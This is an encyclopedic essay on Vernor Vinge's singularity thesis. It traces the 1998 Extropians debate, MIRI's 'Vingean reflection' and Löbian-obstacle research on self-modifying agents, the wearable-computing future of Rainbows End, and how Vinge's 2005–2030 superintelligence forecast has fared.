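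Much of the exchange was scientific criticism by ordinary standards. The editor invited opponents, and the author replied in public. Hanson made a case about growth that would have suited an economics seminar and specified what to measure, but nobody measured it. While disputing Yudkowsky's version of the argument, Hanson asked whether anyone had figures on how many people worked on computer hardware, the number he needed. The discussion ended two days later. The senior scientists had stayed away, and no referees reviewed the contributions before publication. Yudkowsky wrote a parody in the style of the King James Bible in which the singularity appears to each man according to his profession and "they are still debating." In it, the mathematician sees models break down and the economist sees a violation of the laws of economics.

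Some of the debaters continued the discussion in universities. Bostrom founded the institute at Oxford where Sandberg wrote his review, and Hanson became a professor of economics. In 2013 Wiley reprinted eight of the thirteen comments as a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology that also contains Vinge's essay. The chapter does not credit Vinge as an author, so the book includes his strongest claims and the objections to them but apparently omits the replies in which he softened those claims.

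## Vinge's unpredictability claim in AI alignment research

Eliezer Yudkowsky developed Vinge's claim that nobody can predict superhuman minds further than any other commentator in Hanson's 1998 debate. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its staff worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and turned a weaker form of Vinge's claim into a rule in a mathematical theory.

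### Page 47

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post to the Extropians' list on 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky described how he came to the subject. He happened to borrow "True Names" from the library, and on page 47 he read Vinge's prediction of a point in history "where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his life's work. Within months he published an essay, "Staring Into the Singularity", but by 1998 he thought large chunks of it were wrong. He also admitted that his new dream had been suspiciously easy to shape to his own desires.

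The sentence Yudkowsky remembered is not in the novella. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, quotes it from page 47 of *True Names and Other Dangers*, Vinge's 1987 story collection. There Vinge is commenting on "Bookworm, Run!" and has just reported that Campbell refused a story about an amplified human. So Yudkowsky took the idea from Vinge's account of a story Vinge could not write, although the 1993 essay was already in circulation.

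When Hanson tried to keep the debate to Vinge's own concept, Yudkowsky objected that the singularity is an event that happens to a civilization, and that Vinge did not invent it but was "the person who noticed it." On this view, other people can correct Vinge about the singularity. Earlier the same day, Yudkowsky had written that "Unknowability can be a philosophical argument or it can be a cognitive fact." He thought a debate about Vinge's idea had to be about a specific AI, since otherwise the two sides would only trade analogies. When he later restated the unpredictability claim, he used a specific chess program as his example.

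### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. According to Arbital, anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves to build a program that played better than they did. They still knew it would try to win, and they had good reason to think it would beat most people.

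Chess ratings put numbers on this. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a player rated 400 points above the opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−400/400)) = 10/11 ≈ 0.91

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. At 800 points the figure is 0.99. As the gap grows, the weaker player becomes more certain of the result and usually worse at guessing the next move. Yudkowsky called this state of mind Vingean uncertainty.

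Uncertainty about a smarter agent's actions differs from ordinary uncertainty about chance. Suppose you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves at every turn, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue draws its moves from those probabilities. At any given turn you have the same expectations about where the two programs will move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well expect to beat RandomBlue. If you know so little that you give each of twenty legal moves a 5 percent chance, RandomBlue is equally likely to make any of them.

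A surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, whereas one by Deep Blue probably means it has seen something you missed, so you should expect to lose sooner. You believe more about Deep Blue than how likely it is to make each move, because you also know that it finds its moves by searching for winning ones and that you can't carry out that search yourself.

Arbital's entry explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own. Vinge had told Kelly something close to that idea, and Bostrom and Hanson had disputed it in 1998. But to predict what a smarter mind will bring about, you have to know its goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it in, whereas expecting a mind with unknown goals to succeed tells you little about what the world will look like afterward. The entry partly answers this problem by arguing that we could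 recognize some means without knowing the ends. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could infer that it moved electrical power efficiently, whatever the power was for. Vinge was less sure that we would recognize such things, and thought people might mistake a superhuman creation for a force of nature.

A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* raised a different objection, that a person could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. That is true, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. Its moves are unpredictable because people lack the time to compute them. This kind of unpredictability applies to what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind like ours but faster. It leaves open whether some minds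 would be beyond our understanding even if we had unlimited time.

### Approving a successor

The same point applies to an agent that designs another agent or rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky writes in the 2016 Arbital entry *Vingean reflection* that such an agent must approve the new design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. This is Vinge's principle, and Vingean reflection is the reasoning an agent does under that limit. Arbital also has an entry for "Vinge's Law", which says that a fictional character can't be smarter than the author. Campbell had told Vinge nearly the same thing.

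An agent that can't check its successor's actions one by one needs a general reason to trust them. Yudkowsky spoke about a version of this problem at his institute's 2011 Singularity Summit. An unsigned summary, *AI reflection problem*, describes the aim as an AI that can prove things about its own proofs and modify itself based on those proofs.

Yudkowsky worked on the problem with the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff, and refined the results with others, including Paul Christiano, at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. In his announcement of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explains that a "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

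Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote a second paper, "Vingean Reflection". In its abstract, given in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they argue that expected utility maximization, the standard model of a rational agent, can't represent the problem. In this model, an agent works out how good the results of each option would be, on average, and takes the best. To evaluate building a smarter successor, the agent would have to work out everything the successor would choose, so it would already have to be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares therefore studied agents that rely on formal proofs, which can cover many cases at once. They thought real agents were unlikely to act on proofs alone, but they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

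### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof), such as ordinary arithmetic, that is strong enough to express statements about its own proofs. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T can prove P itself.

The proof resembles Curry's paradox. It constructs a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then action b is safe". If T proves L, then T also proves that it has proved L, and the two together give a proof that b is safe. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if it proves L, it proves that b is safe. The trusting assumption is that if T proves b is safe, b is safe. With that assumption added, T proves that if it proves L, b is safe. This is equivalent to L, so T has proved L, and it follows that b is safe. The argument uses no facts about b.

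Suppose a self-modifying agent acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It faces a problem when it tries to build a successor that follows the same rule.

1. The agent can't list what the successor will do, so it needs a general statement that every action the successor takes will be safe.
2. It knows the successor's rule, so it can prove that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
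3. To reach the general statement, it also needs, for every b, the link "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that link for a particular b only if it can prove that b is safe.
5. T can therefore supply the link for every b only if it proves every possible action safe, including blowing up the laboratory, and a system like that is useless for deciding what to do.

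Even if T is perfectly reliable, the agent can't prove this within T. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle doesn't depend on the successor being smarter, because an agent can't approve even an exact copy of itself in this way.

The difficulty extends beyond agents that search for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics.

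One way out is to give the agent a stronger system than its successor's by adding the axiom "whatever T proves is true" to T. The agent can then approve a successor that uses plain T. But that successor can approve only a weaker one, and after enough generations the agents can prove very little. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless line of agents that never fall below a chosen level. He also suggested two more modest solutions, which are to use the successor only to find proofs and not let it act, or to restrict which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. According to its abstract, the tiling paper's methods only partially address the underlying puzzles.

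The post *escaping the loebian obstacle* denies that the obstacle is a real problem and proposes that an agent can hold a belief about its logic without adding it to the axioms. A commenter asked how such a belief would affect the agent's decisions. If it does, it seems to function as an axiom.

### Prices in place of proofs

The other approach is to give up certainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language and improves them over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explained the algorithm as a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it isn't, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. The prices are good enough if no trader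 with an efficient strategy and a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits from them.

An algorithm that meets this condition learns patterns among mathematical statements, often long before it could check them. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, without the usual paradoxes, and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 percent, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90 percent or more. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this trust, because the trust is probabilistic and the algorithm never has to prove that its later self is right.

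That supplies much of what was missing for a self-modifying agent. However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, the algorithm is far too slow to use, and trusting its own later opinions does not yet let an agent decide whether to build a machine that will act on them.

The reflective oracle, another MIRI invention, is an imaginary device that programs can ask about the behavior of other programs, including themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a program that asks whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then does the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random and the program outputs 1 half the time. This solves the problem of self-reference, but Abram Demski, who had worked on tiling at MIRI, counted the oracle as failing the test of Vingean reflection. In *seeking collaborators*, a late-2024 call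 for help, he explained that the solution is too easy because such an oracle can predict the output of any computation, and it is easy to trust somebody when you can foresee everything they will do.

### After MIRI's first papers

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, made Vingean reflection one of four problems in designing reliable agents. By late 2024, Demski knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still working on it, and he was looking for funding. He had lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thought results about probabilities could be strong enough and that the solutions looked less suspicious, but that theoretical work had a long way to go before it could give non-obvious practical advice.

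In 2025 Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved a tiling theorem showing that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its whole policy in advance and does not revise it as it learns more. But the theorem assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which removes the ignorance that makes this an instance of Vinge's problem. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces that assumption with a learning agent based on logical induction. This agent may still overestimate what it would gain by modifying itself, but the average error shrinks to zero over time. The result still requires either assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations are related or an agent that is forced to explore.

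Other recent work accepts less than proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) concludes that better tests alone can't close the gap in certifying self-improvements, and that the only remedy is to restrict the computation, for example to a finite list of proposed changes. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites tiling alongside experiments on language models showing that measures of success can stop being valid as systems evolve. It leaves open whether safeguards survive when language models repeatedly revise the process of improvement.

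Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from approving its copy, can also be used to show that two copies of a program will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do best together by cooperating, but each is tempted to defect. Suppose a program reads its opponent's code, searches for a proof up to a certain length that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When the program plays a copy of itself, if there is a short enough proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to show that such a proof exists once the limit is high enough.

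### What the mathematics owes to Vinge

The Löbian obstacle does not come from Vinge's work. Löb published his theorem ten years before Vinge's first story appeared, in answer to a question from the logician Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. The obstacle arises even when an agent reasons about an exact copy of itself, so it does not depend on superhuman intelligence.

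Researchers have also reached the idea of self-modifying programs by other routes. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine" that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Christiano's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, on Arbital, discusses how to build an agent that can change itself and keep its goal, and attributes the difficulty to an agent's inability to formally trust its own reasoning. It makes this argument without relying on Vinge, but Christiano had taken part in MIRI's workshops, so his account isn't independent of MIRI's work.

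In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) starts from 1980s programming languages that let a program alter its own interpreter, and from Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that invented new rules for itself. She proposes that a language model, a person or a search program suggest each change with a proof, and that a small trusted checker accept or reject it. In her demonstration, the checker allows a change that makes "(2 3 4)" mean 2 × 3 × 4, because it doesn't affect existing programs, and rejects one that would double every numerical result. The checker can change too, but only if another checker one level up approves. Amin mentions neither Vinge nor tiling, and her levels resemble the ladder of stronger and weaker systems that the tiling researchers wanted to avoid.

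Vinge's contribution is the first premise of the argument from Löb's theorem, that the agent can't list its successor's actions. If it could, it would check them one at a time and never need general trust. Yudkowsky found this premise in Vinge's work, though programmers could have found it independently, since every useful program receives inputs that its author never saw. The premise is why Fallenstein and Soares turned away from expected utility and why Demski rejects reflective oracles.

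Yudkowsky kept Vinge's premise that a greater mind is unpredictable, but dropped the conclusion, which Campbell had also drawn, that nobody could write about one. Alignment researchers treated the unpredictability as a constraint on what they had to prove. The word "Vingean" therefore credits Vinge with a question he had doubted anyone could answer.

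## Rainbows End and intelligence amplification through wearable computers

In 1993 Vinge urged people to work on intelligence amplification, and in the 2000s he wrote three pieces of fiction about a near-future San Diego where it is part of daily life. The novella "Fast Times at Fairmont High" came out in 2001. IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers, published the short story *Synthetic Serendipity* (Vinge, 2004), which he reworked for the novel *Rainbows End* (Vinge, 2006), set in 2025. *Vinge's Singular Vision*, published in MIT Technology Review in July 2006, noted that he dedicated the novel to Wikipedia, Google and eBay.

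### Children who outdo their parents

In all three, people wear computers in their clothes, and their contact lenses draw images over whatever they look at. Small network nodes called localizers, scattered everywhere, work out their own positions and relay data. Hal Finney, who had taken part in the 1998 debate, described the effects in *Vinge's Fast Times* (Finney, 2002), a mailing-list post about the novella. A family that wants a green house enters the color in a public database, and everyone sees green. Teenagers edit out their pimples. Pupils who stay at home attend class as ghosts that look solid until somebody walks through them. Finney found all of this completely believable.

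Finney couldn't see how better displays and connections would make children as competent as they are in the novel. They easily solve mathematics problems at the level of the Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for American undergraduates, and one boy takes a couple of hours to learn a programming language that took his father three years. The adults can't compete with them, and the children themselves are afraid of the fifth graders.

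His doubt also applies to the 1993 essay, in which Vinge counted any improvement in access to information as some gain in intelligence. But finding a proof is easier than understanding it. A thirteen-year-old can now hand in correct answers to Putnam problems, but only because an AI system does the mathematics.

In Vinge's story "Synthetic Serendipity," Louise Chumlig teaches Search and Analysis at Fairmont High, where children share classes with old people who need retraining. She tells her students that searching is not enough and that "you've got to know something about something." One of them, Mike Villas, is nearly failing simple mathematics. In shop class he sits with Xiaowen Xu, who once designed a chip that now appears in the museum section of the parts catalog. Medicine has given her back the energy she had at sixty, but she can't understand a current technical paper and still uses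 a laptop.

They decide to build tiny flying machines. Xu can tell from a crude picture that the wings won't be stable, and she works out the power supply with almost no help from a computer. Mike fixes the stability in less than an hour with ready-made software, while Xu would have needed days just to set up the simulations. After three rounds of improvements, all their machines fly. This is the kind of team the essay recommended. It works because Xu can judge the software's output, which Mike could not have done alone.

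Mike's friends, the Radner twins, get an A the same day for a project that came from Vancouver and that they could not have explained. Finney had noticed a lot of cheating in the novella too, and thought the school ignored it because getting help online was a useful skill. Since late 2022, teachers have similarly argued over whether using AI assistants is cheating or a useful skill.

Chumlig's pupils mostly hope to become "top agents", who earn fame and money by coordinating other people's work. Mike first encounters this kind of work when a stranger in the form of a giant lizard offers him money to make friends with the old people at school. The lizard is working for somebody else, and Mike can't see who is at the top of the chain. He realizes the job might help a blackmailer and takes it anyway. He later compares the lizard's English with his teacher's and works out that Chumlig hired him,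 apparently for everyone's good.

A review on the website The Alexandrian gave *Rainbows End* a B+ but called it "a giant step backward" from the novella. Vinge may have had a practical reason for the change, since readers can follow a confused old man more easily than children who outthink every adult, and Campbell had warned him about characters of that kind.

### The poet goes back to school

The old man is Robert Gu, one of America's best-loved poets, who has Alzheimer's disease. Vinge describes his recovery from Gu's point of view. At first Gu perceives only blurs and mumbling. Then he mistakes the girl who takes him out in his wheelchair for his little sister Cara, and he is happy until he remembers that Cara died in 2006, aged fifty-one. The girl is his granddaughter Miri. His son, a Marine officer, is less pleased to have him back, because Gu was cruel to most people and drove his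 wife away with years of subtle abuse.

The treatment leaves Gu looking young. He has lost his gift for poetry and gradually discovers one for machinery. He can't use the tools that everyone else takes for granted, so he has to go to Fairmont High. People control their wearables with slight shrugs and twitches, and send each other silent messages that nobody nearby can detect. A Publishers Weekly reviewer wrote that this feels like telepathy. Gu's daughter-in-law Alice uses the messages to keep talking to her husband in California while she works at a reception in Jakarta.

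A reader of a draft of the 1993 essay feared that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite, but in Vinge's San Diego the old elite are the ones left behind. Ralston Blount, a former university provost in the 2004 story, refused to wear a computer because he thought it demeaning, "like an executive doing his own typing", and says he lost his career because of it. He now claims to have caught up, but when Mike sends him a silent message he answers out loud. The difference comes from habits that children pick up without trying, and from luck with medicine, which cures some old people completely and does little for others. Money isn't the main obstacle, since Xu can afford the best beginner's wearable on the market.

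Alice Gu faces a different danger. The government uses a rapid method called just-in-time training to make her whatever specialist it needs, and repeated treatments can leave a person stuck in one of the specialties. This is a milder version of Focus, the enslavement to a subject in *A Deepness in the Sky*, and the government does not intend to harm her.

Nobody has much privacy either. In the 2004 story, the Department of Homeland Security has its own logic built into all hardware. A group called the Friends of Privacy responds by spreading so many lies that it is hard to learn the truth about anyone. An essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books listed this surveillance among the novel's futuristic features, but did not consider it far-fetched after Edward Snowden's disclosures.

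### Rabbit and the technology of belief

In *Rainbows End*, Günberk Braun, a European intelligence officer, notices that people who had caught a certain disease and then saw an advertisement craved honeyed nougat. His analysts conclude that somebody has tested a weapon called YGBM, for "You-Gotta-Believe-Me", in which the disease prepares the brain to accept a belief from a later message. The trail leads to biological laboratories in San Diego. Braun asks for help from Alfred Vaz, an Indian intelligence chief who is secretly behind the weapon.

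Vaz thinks he is saving the world. Weapons of mass murder have passed from nations to hate groups and then to small criminal gangs, and he expects them to reach "anyone having a bad hair day". He plans to infect whole populations and then put a few commands into broadcasts that everyone watches, so that the world will be "under adult supervision". Vinge used the same phrase about bad hair to describe his own fears in his 2007 interview with Godwin. He shared his villain's fear but found the plan monstrous. Under it, the connections that make people more capable would give one man access to everyone's beliefs.

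The spies can't openly break into American laboratories, so they hire an outsider who appears to them as a cartoon rabbit on a café table in Barcelona. Vaz thinks Rabbit is just competent enough to find some clues and foolish enough for him to mislead. Braun bets that it is a fourteen-year-old showing off. Their Japanese colleague, Keiko Mitsuri, asks what will happen if Rabbit is much more capable than they think, and insists on a plan to destroy it.

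She is right to worry, because Rabbit recruits people who each know only a small part of the job, much as the lizard recruits Mike. It approaches Gu as a disembodied voice and offers to restore his gift for poetry. The spies stop Rabbit by attacking the digital certificates that authenticate it, which also disrupts much legitimate business. They never learn whether it was a program, a person or a group, whereas the warlocks in "True Names" learned that the Mailman was a program.

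### The library and the guillotine

Gu's old colleagues join the scheme because they want to stop a company from digitizing the library of the University of California, San Diego. The company's machines shred the books and blow the scraps down a tunnel lined with cameras, and software matches the torn edges to put the pages back in order. Vinge called the project the Librareome. Biologists had read the human genome in a similar way, by breaking DNA into fragments and using computers to assemble the overlapping pieces. The protest grows into a battle between groups of fans in costume and provides cover for the break-in at the laboratories.

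When the novel appeared, Google was already scanning library books, but it returned them undamaged. Destructive scanning on an industrial scale came later, as a federal court described in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). In February 2024 the AI company Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's scanning project, and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world". His team bought millions of print books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Literary Hub reported that the company called the work Project Panama and planned to scan between 500,000 and two million books in six months.

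The court ruled on 23 June 2025 that this scanning was fair use, an exception to copyright, because Anthropic had only replaced its paper copies with more convenient digital ones, without adding any. Throwing away the originals therefore helped its case. The court also held that training language models on the books was fair use, but that keeping more than seven million pirated copies in a permanent library was not. In 2026 reporters found that Amazon was also cutting up books, and the bookseller Scott Brown estimated that the industry's total could easily exceed 50 million books.

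Vinge foresaw that companies would destroy books to scan them, but not why. The company in his novel wants to make the books searchable, whereas the real companies wanted to teach machines to write. Lemire (2015), checking the novel's predictions halfway to 2025, asked whether AI would ever be able to search through all the old books and report back coherently, and answered "Maybe." Within ten years, AI could do this. The real companies also bought mostly ordinary secondhand copies, so libraries kept theirs, and the public responded with angry articles rather than a battle.

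### Glasses without a picture

Lemire also pointed out that Vinge wrote the novel before the first iPhone. In his 1993 essay, Vinge had called for ways to use computers and networks without being "tied to one spot", and he expected this to happen without special encouragement because businesses were already paying for it. He was right, but it happened through phones, which people have to take out and look at.

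Wearable displays have developed much more slowly. Around 2013, a Kara.Reviews review of *Rainbows End* described 2025 as a totally realistic date for the novel's wearables, with Google Glass as the first step. Google stopped selling Glass to the public in 2015. The startup Mojo Vision built a contact lens with a tiny display, which its chief executive tried on in 2022, but shelved it early the next year.

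Shipments of smart glasses in the first half of 2026 were more than three and a half times those of a year earlier, and 96% of the glasses had no display, according to Tang (2026) in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*. These have cameras, microphones and speakers, so an assistant can describe what the wearer is looking at but can't overlay images on it. Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*, reports that Meta made 94% of them, and that shipments of augmented-reality glasses, which do have displays, rose 449% from a low base.

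Other firms count differently. Omdia counted 4.2 million AI glasses shipped in the same six months, more than double the number a year before, according to Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1* (2026). IDC counted 3.547 million smart eyewear shipments in the second quarter alone, up 35.3% from about 2.6 million a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). By any of these counts, the market is far smaller than that for smartphones, which sell more than a billion a year. If Tang's 4% share for glasses with displays also held for Omdia's total, makers shipped only about 170,000 such pairs worldwide in half a year.

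The closest product to Vinge's wearables in the real 2025 was probably the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which went on sale that September for $799. It has a small screen in one lens and a wristband that detects muscle signals, so slight finger movements work as commands, like Mike's twitches. But the screen covers only a small part of the wearer's view, and the wearer can't make a house look green to other people, as in the novel.

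In December 2025, a blogger who writes about role-playing games assessed the novel in *Imagining the Far-Future Year of 2025*. The blogger credits Vinge with foreseeing the fight over digitized books, the changes in education, children's instinctive fluency with new technology and the power of online fandoms. The blogger's main criticism is that augmented reality has not become part of everyday life, but the post ends up suggesting the real world may look more like the novel by the 2040s or 2050s.

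Metavert's *Rainbows End*, an undated and unsigned page written after 2025, also notes how far current headsets are from contact lenses. It praises Vinge for predicting filter bubbles through "belief circles", groups whose members see the same imaginary world laid over the real one. That comparison is a little generous, because people in the fiction knowingly join a circle and help to build it, while someone in a filter bubble may not know that software has chosen what to show them.

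### Chess teams, group minds and brain links

Vinge proposed in the 1993 essay that chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost to Deep Blue the year before, played such a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their better method of working with the programs.

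Teams of humans and computers seem to have kept an edge over computers alone for about fifteen years after León, though the edge shrank gradually, so the end date is disputable. By 2017 a program could win a tournament of this kind without human help. Players in top-level correspondence chess are still allowed to consult computers, and almost all their games are draws. Once the program nearly always has the better move, a human who overrules it usually plays a worse one.

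This is also true outside chess. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT analyzed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Vinge asked how much better a person could become with a program's help, and for a given task that depends on how good the program has become.

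He also had high hopes for groups working over networks. His evidence was Usenet, whose "group mind" he credited with keeping contemporary computer systems from collapsing under their own complexity. Some later groups fit the description well. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help find a new proof of a difficult theorem, and dozens of people had the main argument in under two months. Programmers answered one another's questions on the website Stack Overflow, much as the novel's characters do on their answer boards. None of these groups became a superhuman intelligence, and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 the number of new questions on Stack Overflow fell to a small fraction of what it had been. Programmers instead asked AI systems that had learned partly from the site's old answers.

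Vinge admired Karl Sims, who let people choose among computer-generated images and bred new ones from their choices. Vinge wanted to merge human taste and machine skill more closely. Image generators now produce a finished picture from one typed sentence, which requires less human skill than he had in mind.

Brain interfaces have advanced most slowly, although they have reached the patients Vinge thought would benefit first. In 2023 researchers in San Francisco and Berkeley reported on a woman who had been unable to speak since a stroke 18 years earlier. Electrodes on the surface of her brain let a computer turn her attempts at speech into text at 78 words a minute, up from about 14 with her previous device, though it got about a quarter of the words wrong. Sent as ordinary 8-bit characters, that is roughly 60 bits per second, more than half the 100 Vinge had suggested for stroke victims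 three decades earlier. The implant restored part of an ability that most people have, but no implant has yet made a healthy person more intelligent.

### Why AI overtook the easier route

AI advanced faster than intelligence amplification, which Vinge had expected to be the easier route to superhuman intelligence. He thought AI researchers would first have to work out what a mind is. They still have no theory of that, but they trained large neural networks on things people had written, and the networks learned much of the ability behind the writing. Most of that writing was available because people had spent thirty years putting their knowledge on the Internet, which Vinge had considered the fastest-progressing amplification project.

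Improvements to AI can also spread faster than improvements to brain implants. A better model can reach every user on the day of its release, whereas an implant needs years of trials and a surgeon for every patient, and can't easily be replaced when a better one comes out.

That speed has made AI the most widely used form of intelligence amplification. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion by September 2026. The characters in Vinge's 2025 have nothing like it. They can call up the image of a castle or a dinosaur with a shrug, but for answers they ask other people, pay a stranger or take Ms. Chumlig's class.

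By the essay's loose standard, ChatGPT has amplified more people than wearables have. But Vinge hoped amplification would let people take part in the coming change, and whether an assistant does that depends on the user. Someone like Dr. Xu, who knows enough to see when the wings won't hold, can build more with its help than she could alone, while the Radner twins could use it to get another A.

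## The forecast of 2005 to 2030 and how it has fared

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote of the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He expected intelligence amplification to be the easier route, but his forecast did not depend on which route succeeded. As of December 2026, the forecast period has four years left.

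### The date, the speed and the end of the human era

Readers tend to treat the essay's three claims as one. The first is the date. The second is that progress would then become much faster, with the post-human era beginning perhaps a month or two later, or a day or two. The third is that the human era would be over. In a Wired interview excerpted in Elon University's collection of old predictions, Vinge compared this to the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom. So the human era ends when people are no longer the most capable minds, whether or not anybody dies.

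Any of these claims could be wrong even if the others were right. For example, superhuman machines might arrive in 2029 but change the world only gradually, or arrive in 2050 and change it in a week.

The abstract sets an earlier deadline than the text. It says that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4, which fell well short of the best human minds. On a lenient reading, the abstract promised only the means, which may have existed by then if enlarging models of the same kind eventually produces superhuman intelligence. It is fairer to judge the forecast by the 2030 limit, because Vinge kept repeating it. He also wrote of seeing these events from a distance of twenty years, which suggests that his own best guess was around 2013.

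Vinge based the forecast on the trend in computer hardware. Most participants in the 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's dates are almost the same, so he doesn't seem to have added any years for software, which he expected to lag behind hardware.

Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power at about ten trillion operations a second. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, passed that figure in 2002, and a $700 graphics card did so in 2017. No superhuman mind followed either one, so matching the brain on Moravec's measure was not enough to produce one.

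### Twenty-five years of restatements

Vinge kept his forecast but added more qualifications to it. In the 1997 interview that More quotes, he said his estimates had not changed (though he gave the earlier limit as 2004) and called the singularity "one of the more plausible scenarios", not a certainty. In a note he added to the essay in 2003, he still found the range reasonable. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely non-catastrophic future.

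In 2009 he told McCauley that he would add an exception to his timeline for catastrophes such as nuclear war. Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that friends now asked him whether we were on schedule, and that he still thought we were. He said much the same in a 2011 interview, Ottinger's *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*. At 73, in an interview for the consulting firm Roland Berger's magazine, *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence had not arrived by 2030, if it was possible at all.

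The exception for catastrophes is reasonable, since a nuclear war would not be evidence for or against his view of technology. The words "if such a development is possible" are more of a problem, because if nothing has happened by the end of 2030, a defender could say that superhuman intelligence was impossible and the forecast never applied. Vinge had also discussed that possibility in 1993, but his original sentence is a plain prediction that can be wrong.

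### The 1998 ranking

During the Extropians' debate in September 1998, Vinge ranked the possible futures by likelihood, while calling it "really foolish" to bet on them.

1. A very hard takeoff from "fine-grained distribution", meaning huge numbers of small networked processors in everyday objects.
2. No singularity, because programmers never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
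3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's name for humanity and its technology as a single superorganism.

Vinge expected Metaman to be a gentle transition. He recalled that when he spoke in 1982, someone in the audience said this version of the transition had happened centuries ago.

The ranking leaves out building a separate artificial mind, the route that has since gone furthest. Vinge continued to favor networked processors, which he came to call Digital Gaia, and in 2010 he described them as a "clearcut, credible path". He told McCauley in 2009 that pure AI had "been in eclipse" but that the supercomputers of the 2010s might produce surprises. In 2012 a neural network trained by researchers in Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the present era of AI began. Small processors are now everywhere, but the most capable AI systems run in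 large data centers.

The second entry makes the forecast harder to interpret. If Vinge thought a future without a singularity was the second most likely outcome, he should not have been very surprised to reach 2031 without one. Either he meant the dates to apply only if the singularity happened, as he said more clearly in 2018, or he thought a future without one was much less likely than a hard takeoff, though he never gave percentages.

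### Murphy's Counterpoint

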